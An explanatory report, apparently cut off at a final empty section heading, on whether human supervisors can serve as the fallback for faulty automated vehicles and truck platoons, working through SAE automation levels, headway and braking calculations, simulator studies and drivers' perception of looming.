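# Human supervisors as the fallback for faulty automated vehicles, and the limits of relying on them

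## What does it mean for a human to be the fallback?

An automated vehicle steers, brakes or accelerates by itself for some or all of a journey, using sensors, software and, in some designs, radio messages from other vehicles. It needs a fallback, someone or something that takes over the driving or brings the vehicle to a safe state when the automation fails or reaches its limits. Many designs give that job to a human, usually a driver who sits behind the wheel but does little or none of the driving. This arrangement is especially difficult in truck platooning, where heavy trucks follow one another under automatic control at gaps much shorter than a careful driver would keep.

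Suppose two trucks are travelling at 80 km/h, the second 10 m behind the first and using radio messages from it to help keep that distance. The radio link fails just as the leading driver brakes hard for a stopped car. The second truck starts to brake only when its own radar detects the shrinking gap, which may be too late. The designers knew that radio links fail, and they relied on the second truck's driver to see the trouble and brake. But that driver is looking at the back of a trailer and has not touched the pedals for an hour, and the truck covers 10 m in less than half a second.

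The example is invented, but the same problem arises in real design work. Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues (2015), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) for Truck Platooning*, planned a three-truck system for the University of California's PATH programme and Volvo. The trucks would exchange ten messages a second. They reasoned that losing one message, or even several, should do no harm unless a truck had to brake hard at that moment. After 1 to 2 seconds without contact, the trucks would open up a longer gap. That rule is sensible for nearly every lost message, but it doesn't help when a message is lost just as a truck brakes hard. PATH had some protection, since it planned for gaps wider than 10 m and its Volvo trucks could brake hard on radar alone. For a system that cannot stop the truck by itself, PATH planned to warn the driver, who would take over the braking.

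### How trucks follow each other

Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which many cars and trucks already have, measures the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead with radar or a similar sensor, then controls the throttle and brakes to keep a gap the driver has chosen. The gap has to be fairly long because the sensor can register a slowdown only after the vehicle ahead has begun to slow, and processing the signal takes more time. In a line of such vehicles, these delays add up and can turn a mild slowdown at the front into hard braking at the back, an effect engineers call string instability.

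Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds radio communication between vehicles to ACC. When the lead truck in PATH's three-truck line brakes, it broadcasts the braking command. Messages go out ten times a second, so every follower receives the command within 100 milliseconds and can start braking sooner than any driver could react. CACC can therefore run at shorter gaps than ACC. It automates only speed, so the driver still has to steer and watch the road.

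Nowakowski and colleagues reserve the word "platoon" for trucks that also steer themselves and hold a fixed distance in metres at any speed, as if joined by a tow bar. The platoon stays stable only if the leader keeps broadcasting its behaviour to every truck behind, so a radio failure matters more than it does under CACC. CACC instead holds a constant time headway, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed. (Headway here refers to the empty space between vehicles, as it often does in writing on platooning, though traffic engineers traditionally measure it from front bumper to front bumper.) At 65 mph, a headway of 0.6 s is about 17.5 m. Other researchers use "platoon" more loosely. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) applies it to any line of vehicles that combines radio and automation to keep short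 headways, with or without automatic steering.

Driving close behind another truck is attractive mainly because it reduces air resistance, which accounts for much of a truck's fuel use at motorway speed. PATH's earlier tests at gaps of 3 to 6 m found fuel savings of up to 14.5% at 6 m, and Nowakowski and colleagues cite potential energy savings as high as 20% to 25% across several projects. Short gaps also take up less road. At 80 km/h, a headway of 1.5 s leaves 33 m of empty lane, while one of 0.5 s leaves 11 m. On busy roads, though, other drivers may cut in between the trucks. In the German KONVOI project, this happened so often that it eliminated most of the expected fuel savings.

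### Where platoons drive in 2026

In 2026, platooning is still mostly limited to trials and single hauls. In Europe, ENSEMBLE, a joint project of truck makers, has driven up to seven trucks of different brands together in real traffic (Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues, *V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels*, 2022). In the United States, the defence company Kratos moved racing equipment from Charlotte, North Carolina, to San Diego with a human-driven lead truck and one automated follower, which a safety rider supervised from on board (Truck News, *Kratos completes cross-country autonomous platooning deployment*). Ohio and Indiana put two trucks with platooning technology on Interstate 70 in April 2025. In March 2026 they added three trucks with driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping (Land Line, *More automated trucks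 hit I-70*, 2026). All of these Ohio and Indiana trucks have a professional driver in the seat.

China may have gone further, according to a second-hand account in Pakistan Times, *China Tests AI-Powered Truck Convoys With One Driver Leading Multiple Vehicles*. It reports that Pony.ai won approval in December 2024 to test platoons on motorways linking Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, with nobody behind the wheel of the following trucks. Pony.ai and the manufacturer SANY have also worked on a convoy of one lead truck and four automated followers, which SANY estimates could cut the cost per kilometre by about 29%. At Shanghai's Yangshan port, human-led platoons already carry containers. A following truck with an empty cab has no driver to take over, so these Chinese designs need a different fallback from the one in Ohio.

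### Who watches the road, and who takes over

The usual vocabulary for this comes from SAE, an engineering society whose standard J3016 sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for the fallback.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises it the whole time. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *levels of automation* says the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". At Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task while it is on, but a person must respond when it requests help. The role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* calls this person the "fallback-ready user". At Level 4 the system must cope even if the human does not respond, according to an older version of the definitions in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*. The 2021 revision of J3016 made the distinction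 slightly less sharp. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that a Level 3 system may have some automated fallback of its own, and a Level 4 system may send alerts to the people inside. The practical difference is that safety is allowed to depend on the human's response at Level 3 but not at Level 4.

SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines each party's role by what the design expects, not by what the party actually does. A driver who ignores the road with ACC switched on "still has the role of driver". This is reasonable, because a classification cannot depend on whether a particular driver is paying attention. But it means a level identifies only who is meant to be the fallback, not whether that person is able to do the job.

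The phrase "a human will take over" covers several different jobs. The simplest is constant monitoring, which the driver must do at Level 2 and also with ACC or CACC alone, which count as Level 1 because they control only speed. The monitoring driver has to catch whatever the automation misses, including failures that trigger no warning. In a platoon, the truck in front blocks that driver's view of the road, and a camera picture from the lead truck, where there is one, only partly replaces it.

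A Level 3 driver may look away from the road but must take over when the system requests it. If the automation fails to detect the problem, no request comes and the driver keeps looking away. Few people drive Level 3 cars at present, and the number may be falling. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year, that Mercedes-Benz will probably drop its own from two models, and that Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. It attributes these decisions to cost, weak demand, slow regulation and the manufacturer's liability while the system is on. For now, the same carmakers are moving toward more capable Level 2 systems, some of them hands-free, which leave the driver responsible throughout and require them to watch the road continuously.

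Safety operators have a different role. They ride in test vehicles that are eventually meant to run without a human. In Texas, International and PlusAI have run automated trucks on real freight between Temple and Laredo since November 2025, with professional safety drivers on board, and FreightWaves' *International, PlusAI and Ryder launch autonomous trial on Texas lane* puts the automated share of the route at roughly 92%. A clean record in such a trial reflects both the software and an attentive professional, and it is hard to separate their contributions. Similarly, American researchers in the 1990s aimed for Level 4 platoons in dedicated lanes, but the vehicles they demonstrated ran at Level 2 because test drivers supervised them continuously and stood ready to step in.

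The remote assistant is the one people most often mistake for a driver. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that a remote assistant can tell a stuck vehicle where to go but does not take over the driving. The SAE standard treats remote driving, in which a distant human performs the whole driving task, as a separate activity. Remote assistance has become routine enough for an industry consortium, AVSC (2026), to publish a common baseline for training and testing remote assistants. But a Level 4 vehicle has to keep itself safe while it waits for advice, so the vehicle itself is the fallback.

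### What has to go right

"The driver can intervene" sounds like one assumption. It is at least six, and each depends on the ones before it:

1. The fault produces some sign that a human could perceive.
2. The human perceives it.
3. The human works out what it means.
4. The controls work, and the human can reach them.
5. The human chooses an action that helps.
6. The human completes that action before a crash becomes unavoidable.

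If $p_i$ is the probability that link $i$ holds, given that the earlier links held, then the probability of a successful rescue is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6.$$

If each of the six links holds 95% of the time, the chance that all six hold is about 74%. At 99% each, it is about 94%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured all six for a platoon. The exact values matter less than the fact that the chances multiply. If any one link always fails, the overall chance is zero, however reliable the other five are.

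No step in handing control to a human can be taken for granted. Calvert and colleagues point to a crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing truck because unusual light had misled its sensors. The automation was working as built, so there was no malfunction to trigger a warning. The researchers expect a system to detect major malfunctions easily, but think a minor one could go unrecognised and do as much damage. They also worry about mode confusion, where the driver is unsure whether the human or the system is in control. A driver in that state may see the problem but wait for the vehicle to deal with it.

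Relying on a human fallback also assumes that the controls work. PATH planned to fit its research trucks with an emergency kill switch in case pressing the brake or the cancel button failed to disengage the automation. But the trucks behind rely on data broadcast by the truck in front, and a controller that fails to disengage may also be sending false data. Nowakowski and colleagues therefore wanted the radio to keep broadcasting, but with a signal that the driver had pulled the switch. Otherwise, the fault could affect the next truck even if the switch saved the first.

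Choosing the right action is also harder in a platoon than in a single vehicle. If a lone truck driver spots debris on the road, changing lanes is often the best response. If the driver is leading a line of trucks, the same lane change leaves the debris in front of the second driver, who could not see it before and has little or no time to react. For its road tests, PATH planned to seat an extra person in the lead truck, whose job included warning the following drivers of hazards by radio.

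Calvert and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an attentive driver cannot prevent a crash. Three trucks approach roadworks that close their lane. The leading driver expects the automation to change lanes, realises late that it will not, and swerves into the open lane. The manoeuvre is too sharp for the second truck's automation to copy, so it issues a take-over request. At 20 m/s with about 30 m left, its driver has 1.5 seconds to respond. The driver was monitoring properly and had already seen the roadworks, the controls presumably work, and it is clear enough what to do. The truck still crashes into the work zone, and the third truck follows it in. A thought experiment cannot show how often this would happen, but it does show that attention alone is not enough. In their terms, the system handed over operational control to someone who could not exercise it. In their summary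 of platooning designs, Calvert and colleagues name the driver as fallback in "supported" platoons, where drivers stay responsible, but only "as long it is safe and the driver can react in time".

ENSEMBLE met the same difficulty with its first design, which kept every driver responsible at a headway of 0.8 s, about 18 m at 80 km/h. A preliminary safety analysis rated that design ASIL D, the most demanding grade in the automotive functional-safety standard ISO 26262. Willemsen and colleagues trace the rating to the combination of a responsible driver and so short a gap, and write that having the driver as a backup means giving the driver enough time to react. The project replaced that design with two others. In the Platooning Support Function, the drivers remain responsible and the headway grows to around 1.5 s, which is no shorter than ordinary ACC allows. In the Platooning Autonomous Function,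 only the lead truck has a responsible driver, the followers handle their own faults, and the headway might shrink to 0.5 s. ENSEMBLE built and drove only the Support Function. The Autonomous Function remained a design, partly because each truck would first need a reliable estimate of how hard it and the truck ahead can brake.

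## How much time does a fault in a platoon leave?

The speed, the gap and the rate at which each truck can brake are enough to calculate how much time the gap leaves, whether it is ENSEMBLE's original 0.8 s or longer.

Two vehicles drive in the same lane at the same speed $v$, with a gap $g$ between them. The leader starts to brake at a constant rate $a$. The follower continues at speed $v$ for a delay $t$ after that, then brakes at the same rate. During the delay, the follower's driver notices the trouble, decides to brake and moves a foot to the pedal, and the brakes take hold. The automation does not brake during this time, because the fault is its failure to respond.

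Once a vehicle is braking, it needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. That distance is the same for both vehicles, so it cancels. What remains is the stretch $vt$ that the follower covers before its brakes take hold. When both vehicles have stopped, the gap between them is

$$g_{\text{final}} = g - vt.$$

This is also the smallest gap at any point, since the follower is never slower than the leader during the stop. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) proves a more general version: if two vehicles brake at the same maximum rate, the gap either only shrinks or only grows, whatever speeds they start from. So the vehicles avoid a crash only if

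$$g \ge vt, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \frac{g}{v} \ge t.$$

The fraction $g/v$ is the time headway. With equal brakes, the headway must be at least as long as the response time. The braking rate doesn't appear in the condition, so fitting better brakes to both trucks gives the driver no more time.

The same rule explains some very short delay limits in the engineering literature. *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* (2016) finds that when cars with similar brakes follow each other at 2 m, the total delay must not exceed 80 milliseconds at 25 m/s, or 57 milliseconds at 35 m/s. Both limits are 2 m divided by the speed.

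### Ten metres at 80 km/h

The two trucks from the start of this report were 10 m apart at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), so their headway was 10 / 22.2 = 0.45 s. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower can brake equally hard, the follower's driver has 0.45 s to get the brakes working.

If the leader brakes more gently, the follower can make up for a late start by braking harder than the leader. The gap is then smallest when the two speeds match, and after that it grows again. Call the leader's braking rate $a_L$ and the follower's $a_F$. During the delay the leader loses speed $a_L t$, and the gap shrinks by $\tfrac12 a_L t^2$. Once the follower brakes, the difference in speed falls at the rate $a_F - a_L$, and the gap shrinks by a further $(a_L t)^2 / 2(a_F - a_L)$ before the speeds match. If those two losses together use up exactly the whole gap, the delay is the longest the driver can afford:

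$$t_{\max} = \sqrt{2g\left(\frac{1}{a_L} - \frac{1}{a_F}\right)}.$$

With the leader braking at 2 m/s², the gap loses $t^2$ during the delay and $t^2/2$ afterwards. Setting $1.5\,t^2 = 10$ gives 2.6 s. At 4 m/s², the losses are $2t^2$ and $4t^2$, and $6t^2 = 10$ gives 1.3 s. The formula works only if the speeds match before the leader has stopped. They do in both cases, after about 3.9 s, whereas the leader needs 11.1 s to stop at the gentler rate and 5.6 s at the harder one. At 6 m/s² the follower has no braking in reserve, so the simple headway rule applies and the answer is 0.45 s. (Speed, gap and braking rates here are the ones that Hager, Sabry and colleagues (2026), in *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning*, used for a simulator experiment.)

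The gentler cases are easy to get wrong. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* (Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues, 2022) derives the general formulas behind the special cases above. It also identifies a gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules from researchers at Mobileye and Intel. RSS in effect compares where the two vehicles come to rest. When the follower has the better brakes, the vehicles may collide before either stops, so the RSS distance can be too short. In the 2 m/s² example, comparing only the stopping points would allow a delay of 4.2 s, but a follower that never braked would hit the leader after 3.2 s.

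If the driver has a response time of 1.5 s and the leader brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by ½ × 6 × 1.5² = 6.75 m before the follower's brakes take hold, leaving 3.25 m. The leader is by then 6 × 1.5 = 9 m/s slower than the follower. Both trucks now brake equally hard, so that difference stays constant, and 0.36 s later the follower hits the leader at a relative speed of 9 m/s, or about 32 km/h, with its brakes fully on.

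If nobody in the following truck did anything, it would hit the leader after 1.8 s. A driver who responds after 0.45 s but before the impact can only make the crash milder. That may still matter a lot, since a driver who responded in 1 s would hit the leader at 6 m/s, compared with 9 m/s for a 1.5 s response. If the leader brakes at 2 m/s² instead, a 1.5 s response avoids a crash with 6.6 m to spare. At 4 m/s², the same response results in a collision at 3.7 m/s.

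### Unequal brakes, heavy loads and wet roads

Two trucks rarely brake equally well. If the follower has the weaker brakes, it needs a longer distance to stop, and the gap has to cover the difference as well as the delay:

$$g \ge vt + \frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_F} - \frac{1}{a_L}\right).$$

If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower at 5 m/s², the second term is 8.2 m at 80 km/h. That leaves 1.8 m of the 10 m gap for the response, which the truck covers in 0.08 s. If the follower can brake at no more than about 4.8 m/s², it hits the leader even when both start braking at the same instant, so neither a driver nor a computer can prevent the collision by reacting faster.

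Trucks without any defect can differ this much. If the brakes rather than the tyres set the limit, 20% more mass cuts deceleration from 6 m/s² to 5. In *Concept framework for the safety assessment of platooning trucks* (Op den Camp and van de Sluis, 2020), each truck therefore reports its braking capability, which depends partly on its payload, and the leader brakes no harder than the truck with the least braking capability can. This rule makes sense in the paper's example, where the platoon approaches the tail of a traffic jam that the lead driver can see from far off. It helps less when something appears close in front, because the leader may have to choose between hitting it and braking harder than the trucks behind can.

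*A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) shows this trade-off for vehicles 18.3 m apart with an unreliable radio link. Harder braking shortened the leader's stopping distance but also reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles, and braking beyond a certain strength made a collision within the platoon very likely.

*Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* points out that the whole platoon could close up safely if the truck with the weakest brakes were instead put at the front, so that every follower could outbrake the vehicle ahead. But the truck least able to stop would then be the first to meet any hazard on the road.

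The results are much better for identical trucks. Alam, Gattami and colleagues (2014), in *Guaranteeing safety for heavy duty vehicle platooning*, modelled the problem as a game in which the lead truck tries to cause a collision and the follower tries to avoid one. They checked the results with Scania trucks on a test site near Stockholm, and concluded that two identical trucks under automatic control could keep a distance of 1.2 m at the legal speed limit. A truck covers that distance in about 0.05 s. The finding is a good argument for automatic braking, but it doesn't apply to human drivers.

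It also does not carry over to a mixed line of trucks. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) attributes the real lower limit on spacing to differences in brakes and tyre grip. In its simulations of identical vehicles, the smallest gap stopped shrinking behind the first vehicle to reach full braking, however long the platoon was. That suggests the two-truck calculation is a fair guide to a longer line of similar trucks. The researchers had too few test vehicles to find out what happens when the trucks differ.

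Suppose rain halves the grip of both trucks, so that neither can brake at more than 3 m/s². If both brake as hard as they can, the driver still has 0.45 s, because the braking rate cancels as before. A driver who takes 1.5 s even has a milder crash, at 4.5 m/s. But the follower has lost most of its reserve braking for gentler stops. With the leader braking at 2 m/s², the longest tolerable delay drops from 2.6 s to 1.8 s. If worn tyres limit the follower to 3 m/s² while the leader can still manage 4 m/s² on the wet road, the follower needs about 21 m more to stop, which is twice the gap.

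Brake lag further reduces the time the driver has to react. These calculations measure time from when the leader starts to slow down, so the time the follower's brakes need to build up force must be subtracted from the driver's reaction time. If the brakes need 0.3 s, a budget of 0.45 s leaves the driver 0.15 s. The leader's brakes lag too, so a radio message sent when the leader's driver presses the pedal would recover some of this time, but the radio may be what has failed.

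### When the fault speeds the follower up

A controller acting on wrong data might accelerate the follower instead of just failing to brake. If the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² from the same 10 m gap while the leader holds a steady speed, the driver has to brake within 2.7 s. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² just as the follower starts to accelerate, the driver has only 0.33 s. A driver who takes 1.5 s then hits the leader at 12 m/s, compared with 9 m/s when the follower only fails to brake.

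RSS builds this worst case into its safe distance. The proof in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) assumes that the follower accelerates as hard as it can for the whole response time, then brakes only at a comfortable rate, while the leader makes an emergency stop. Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 s for the response time, 2 m/s² for the follower's acceleration, and 4 m/s² and 8 m/s² for the follower's and leader's braking. At 80 km/h these give a safe distance of 41 m, of which about 31 m comes from the unequal braking. With a response time of 1.5 s, the distance grows to 84 m, which is too long for a platoon.

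The acceleration term is pessimistic for heavy trucks, because a loaded truck at 80 km/h has little engine power to spare and couldn't accelerate at anything close to 2 m/s². Unequal brakes are a bigger worry for trucks than unwanted acceleration, which matters more in platoons of cars.

RSS may be too optimistic for platoons in another respect. Its rules don't cover a vehicle in front that stops suddenly for a freak reason, such as being hit by a comet, which is Hasuo's example. In a platoon, an ordinary collision can have a similar effect. If the second truck hits something solid and stops dead, the third needs more than 40 m to stop from 80 km/h at 6 m/s², even if it brakes without delay. A crash near the front can therefore leave every driver behind it with no time to respond.

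### Simulated emergencies

A formula treats the response time as given. Experiments with people and driver models show what else goes wrong.

The U.S. Department of Transportation compared two groups of drivers in a simulator while the first vehicle of a platoon braked at 1 g, about 9.8 m/s². In one group, the car sounded an alarm and began to brake by itself at 0.4 g after 0.1 s. Drivers in the other group, who had neither the alarm nor the automatic braking, were more likely to crash. The car ahead of them slowed for 1.9 s before its brake lights came on, so at first they could only notice that it looked bigger. The test can't separate the effect of the alarm from that of the braking, but the automatic braking began sooner than any human could have responded.

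A car that cuts in shortens the gap without anybody braking. Park, Asmussen, Griener and Kim of the University of Virginia tested such cut-ins in virtual reality (*How does a human interact with platooning automated vehicles?*, Roads & Bridges, 2019). Eleven people made 320 runs in which they had to change lanes through a line of eight CACC cars that did not yield. They crashed in 80% of the runs when the platoon kept a headway of 0.6 s, 59% at 0.8 s, 39% at 1.0 s and 16% at 1.4 s.

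The participants drove an ordinary car the whole time, and their difficulty was fitting it into the gap, so these are not crash rates for drivers who take over from automation. The rates are probably also higher than in real traffic, because the task required people to merge. One participant said she would not have merged in a real car at headways below 1.0 s. The experiment does show that a platoon that can't make room for other traffic is dangerous at every headway tested. A cut-in also reduces the time available to the truck behind. If a car 4.5 m long moves into the middle of a 10 m gap at 80 km/h, the truck behind it is left with 2.75 m, or 0.12 s.

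Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, varied the driver's reaction time directly. They connected OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program that people can install in their own cars, to a driving simulator and fed it false perceptions. In some runs it misjudged the distance to the car ahead, in others the curve of the road, and in others both. With no safety measures, every one of these runs ended in an accident. Then the researchers added a simulated driver, with 360 runs for each reaction time, and counted how many accidents the driver prevented:

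| Driver's reaction time | Wrong distance | Wrong road curvature | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53% | 78% | 71% |
| 1.5 s | 55% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.0 s | 55% | 58% | 68% |
| 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| 3.0 s | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| 3.5 s | 42% | 40% | 53% |

Each percentage comes from about 120 runs, so differences of a few points mean little. Drivers who reacted faster clearly did better overall, particularly when the car was steering out of its lane. But when the fault was a wrong distance, a driver who reacted in 1.0 s failed to prevent almost half the accidents and did no better than one who took 2.0 s.

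The likely reason is that the reaction time starts only when something prompts the driver to act. The simulated driver braked in response to particular signs, such as a collision warning, unexpected acceleration or a gap shorter than a car's length. If the sign came late, reacting quickly didn't help much. In the original runs, with a 2.5 s reaction time and no other safety measure, the driver braked in only about two thirds of the wrong-distance cases. Automatic emergency braking prevented all the accidents in that category when it had an independent sensor, but 19% when it relied on the same false data as the rest of the system.

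Chen and colleagues also tested roads with less grip, this time with the driver, a check on unsafe commands, and emergency braking based on the false data all active. Halving the grip made little difference. At a quarter of normal grip, as on ice, the share of accidents prevented fell from 51% to 43% when the fault was a wrong distance, and from 47% to 18% when it was a wrong curvature.

These simulations did not involve a platoon. The simulated car approached a slower vehicle from at least 60 m away, and OpenPilot normally kept a following distance of roughly 24 to 30 m. If anything, these larger distances gave the simulated drivers more time than a driver 10 m behind a trailer would have. The simulated drivers also followed fixed rules, which real drivers don't.

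### When the driver has seconds

The case against the human fallback is strongest at a 10 m gap and full braking, but most motorway braking is gentle and many platoon designs use longer gaps. The table gives the longest tolerable delay at 80 km/h for some other combinations, calculated with the same equations as before. The follower can brake at 6 m/s² unless the row gives another value.

| Situation | Leader brakes at 2 m/s² | At 4 m/s² | At 6 m/s² |
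|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m gap (0.45 s) | 2.6 s | 1.3 s | 0.45 s |
| 10 m gap, follower brakes at 5 m/s² | 2.4 s | 1.0 s | 0.08 s |
| 10 m gap, follower accelerates at 2 m/s² until the driver brakes | 1.6 s | 0.9 s | 0.33 s |
| 18 m gap (0.8 s) | 3.4 s | 1.7 s | 0.8 s |
| 33 m gap (1.5 s) | 4.7 s | 2.4 s | 1.5 s |

At a headway of 1.5 s, an attentive driver has a reasonable chance of coping in every column except the last, where the chance is slim. Even at 10 m, a driver watching the trailer ahead could cope with a leader that slows at 2 m/s². If the leader only lifts off the accelerator and slows at 1 m/s², the driver has about 4 s.

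Traffic simulation gives some support to this milder view. In *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions*, Papadimitriou, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2024) modelled an 11 km stretch of motorway with a congested on-ramp, where ACC and CACC cars handed control back to their drivers after a collision warning. When every car was automated, five runs produced about 5,700 handovers and 91 crashes, a rate of 1.6%. When 40% or fewer of the cars were automated, there were no crashes.

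Short gaps accounted for nearly all of the close calls. The researchers counted a handover as critical if the driver regained control with less than 0.9 s to spare, and 97% of these cases began under CACC. Of those, 66% involved cars set to a gap of 0.6 s and another 27% cars set to 0.7 s. (These are shares of the critical cases, so they also depend on how many cars used each setting.)

The low crash rate depends on optimistic assumptions, however. The simulated drivers were always attentive, and the model gave them take-over times between 1.14 and 3.04 s, with the shortest times for those with the least time available. Real drivers also react faster when a situation is urgent, but a driver who is looking elsewhere can't do so until something draws their attention back. In a meta-analysis cited by Papadimitriou and colleagues, the average take-over time was 2.7 s, which is longer than the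 time available in most cells of the table above.

The time a driver has depends as much on when the fault occurs as on the gap. All these calculations start when something dangerous happens, such as the leader braking, but a fault can begin long before that. If the radio link fails while the leader is cruising on an empty road, and an alarm sounds, the driver may have several minutes to drop back. The driver has only 0.45 s if the leader brakes hard just as the link fails, the rare case that PATH's rule for lost messages did not cover. The driver also has only 0.45 s if the link failed an hour earlier without any warning to the driver, because the first sign of trouble is then the trailer ahead getting closer.

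## Would a supervisor notice that the system is misbehaving?

A driver can respond to a fault only after some sign of it appears, and the sign depends on how the system fails. In an announced failure, the system detects the fault and sounds an alarm. In a silent failure, it gives no warning. The automation in the driver's truck may also be working as designed, but using false data from another vehicle.

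### What reaches the driver

An alarm is the easiest sign to notice, but the system can raise one only for faults it can diagnose. A lost radio link should be easy to diagnose because the messages stop. PATH planned to respond by widening the gap and telling every following driver what had gone wrong. Collision warnings are harder to use in a platoon because they normally sound when a vehicle gets too close to the one ahead, and a platooning truck is always that close. Nowakowski and colleagues expected that designers would have to switch these warnings off or make them less sensitive at the shortest gaps, where drivers have the least time to react, to avoid frequent false alarms.

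Silent failures leave the dashboard looking normal. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes them as cases where the automation keeps controlling the vehicle although its picture of the road is no longer accurate. For example, it may have missed a pedestrian or planned a path through an obstacle. The researchers think silent failures are probably more common in Level 2 vehicles than failures with a take-over request. They cite the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, as an example of a silent failure. Unless a display shows what the system has detected, the driver has to notice the fault from the road and the vehicle's motion.

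Even a perfect self-test of the driver's own truck would not detect false data from another truck. Suppose the lead truck's speed sensor sticks, so the truck keeps broadcasting 80 km/h while it slows down. The follower would pass its self-test because its computer, radio and brakes all work. Cryptographic signatures don't help, because they prove which vehicle sent a message, not that its content is true. *AttentionGuard* (Li, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies attackers who hold valid credentials and send false positions, speeds or accelerations. The driver cannot perceive these messages, only how the truck responds to them.

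A false message can also make a truck brake for no reason. The driver will feel the braking but may not recognise it as a fault, since a platooning truck that is working properly also brakes before its driver can see why. Nowakowski and colleagues wanted the driver's display to explain any abrupt slowdown. But if the display based its explanation on the false message, it would make the mistake more convincing.

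### The growing image of the trailer

If no alarm sounds, the driver's main cue is that the trailer ahead starts to look bigger, which researchers call looming. *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* describes looming as apparently the primary alerting signal for human drivers, and notes that people may raise a hand against an approaching object a second or so before they know what it is.

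A vehicle of width $W$ at distance $g$ fills an angle of about $W/g$ radians in the driver's view. If the gap closes at speed $v_c$, that angle grows at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx \frac{W v_c}{g^2}.$$

Because the gap is squared, the same closing speed produces four times the looming at half the distance.

If a trailer 2.5 m wide is 10 m ahead and the gap is closing at 0.2 m/s, its image grows at 2.5 × 0.2 / 10² = 0.005 rad/s, or about 0.3 degrees per second. Hoffmann and Mortimer (1996), in *Scaling of Relative Velocity Between Vehicles*, found that people could judge closing speed only when the image grew faster than about 0.003 rad/s, and other published thresholds go up to 0.006. So this drift is close to the limit of what a driver can see. Hard braking produces a far stronger signal, as the table shows for the same trailer at 80 km/h.

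| What happens at a 10 m gap | Looming | Compared with 0.003 rad/s | Time the driver has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closes at 0.05 m/s | 0.001 rad/s | 0.4 times | nearly 200 s |
| Gap closes at 0.2 m/s | 0.005 rad/s | 1.7 times | nearly 50 s |
| Leader brakes at 2 m/s² | 0.023 rad/s after 0.45 s | 8 times | 2.6 s |
| Leader brakes at 6 m/s² | 0.077 rad/s after 0.45 s | 25 times | 0.45 s |

Abrupt faults are easy to see but leave almost no time to respond. A slow drift leaves plenty of time but is hard to see, and it reduces the margin for anything that happens later. If the gap closes at 0.05 m/s, the looming does not reach 0.003 rad/s until 71 s later, when the gap has shrunk to about 6.5 m. By then the headway has fallen from 0.45 s to 0.29 s, which is all the time the driver would have if the leader braked hard at that moment.

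At a gap of 33 m, the closing speed has to reach 1.3 m/s before looming exceeds 0.003 rad/s, compared with 0.12 m/s at 10 m. A longer gap therefore makes a drift harder to notice, but the driver is still better off because closing 33 m at 1.3 m/s takes 25 s.

A fixed threshold for detecting looming, the growth of the image of a car as it gets closer, is a simplification. In *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses*, Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues (2021) showed people the back of a car on a screen, sized as if it were 20 or 40 m away. After a random wait, the image grew as if the car were slowing at 0.35 or 0.7 m/s², without brake lights, and people pressed a key as soon as they saw it coming closer. They responded at lower rates of growth when the car was farther away or slowed more gently, whereas a fixed threshold would predict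 the same rate every time. A model in which the brain adds up looming over time until the total is large enough fitted the responses better than a threshold for 21 of the 22 people analysed.

If that is right, the table is a little too pessimistic about slow faults. A driver might detect a drift of less than 0.003 rad/s by adding up a weak signal over many seconds, but only if they watch the trailer the whole time. Markkula and colleagues caution that if the drift is even slower, the accumulated evidence might fade from memory before there is enough of it for the driver to notice.

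Average response times in this experiment's four conditions ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 s, even though the participants sat in a dark room with their chins on a rest, stared at one spot and had nothing else to do. A driver close behind a trailer would have a stronger signal, since a truck 10 m ahead looms about five times as fast as a car 20 m ahead that slows at the same rate. But unlike the participants, a real driver wouldn't know that they were about to be tested.

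Researchers still disagree about how looming leads to braking, and the evidence that looming matters is much firmer than the evidence for any one account of how the brain uses it. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) needed a looming threshold in its driver model to match human brake times behind another vehicle. Without one, the simulated driver braked too early at longer time gaps. However, a review, *Knowing When to Move* (2026), reports that when Xue and colleagues (2018) compared models directly, those that added up looming over time explained braking times better than those that used thresholds. An ordinary statistical regression, fitted to all the data, did better than either.

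### What the trailer hides

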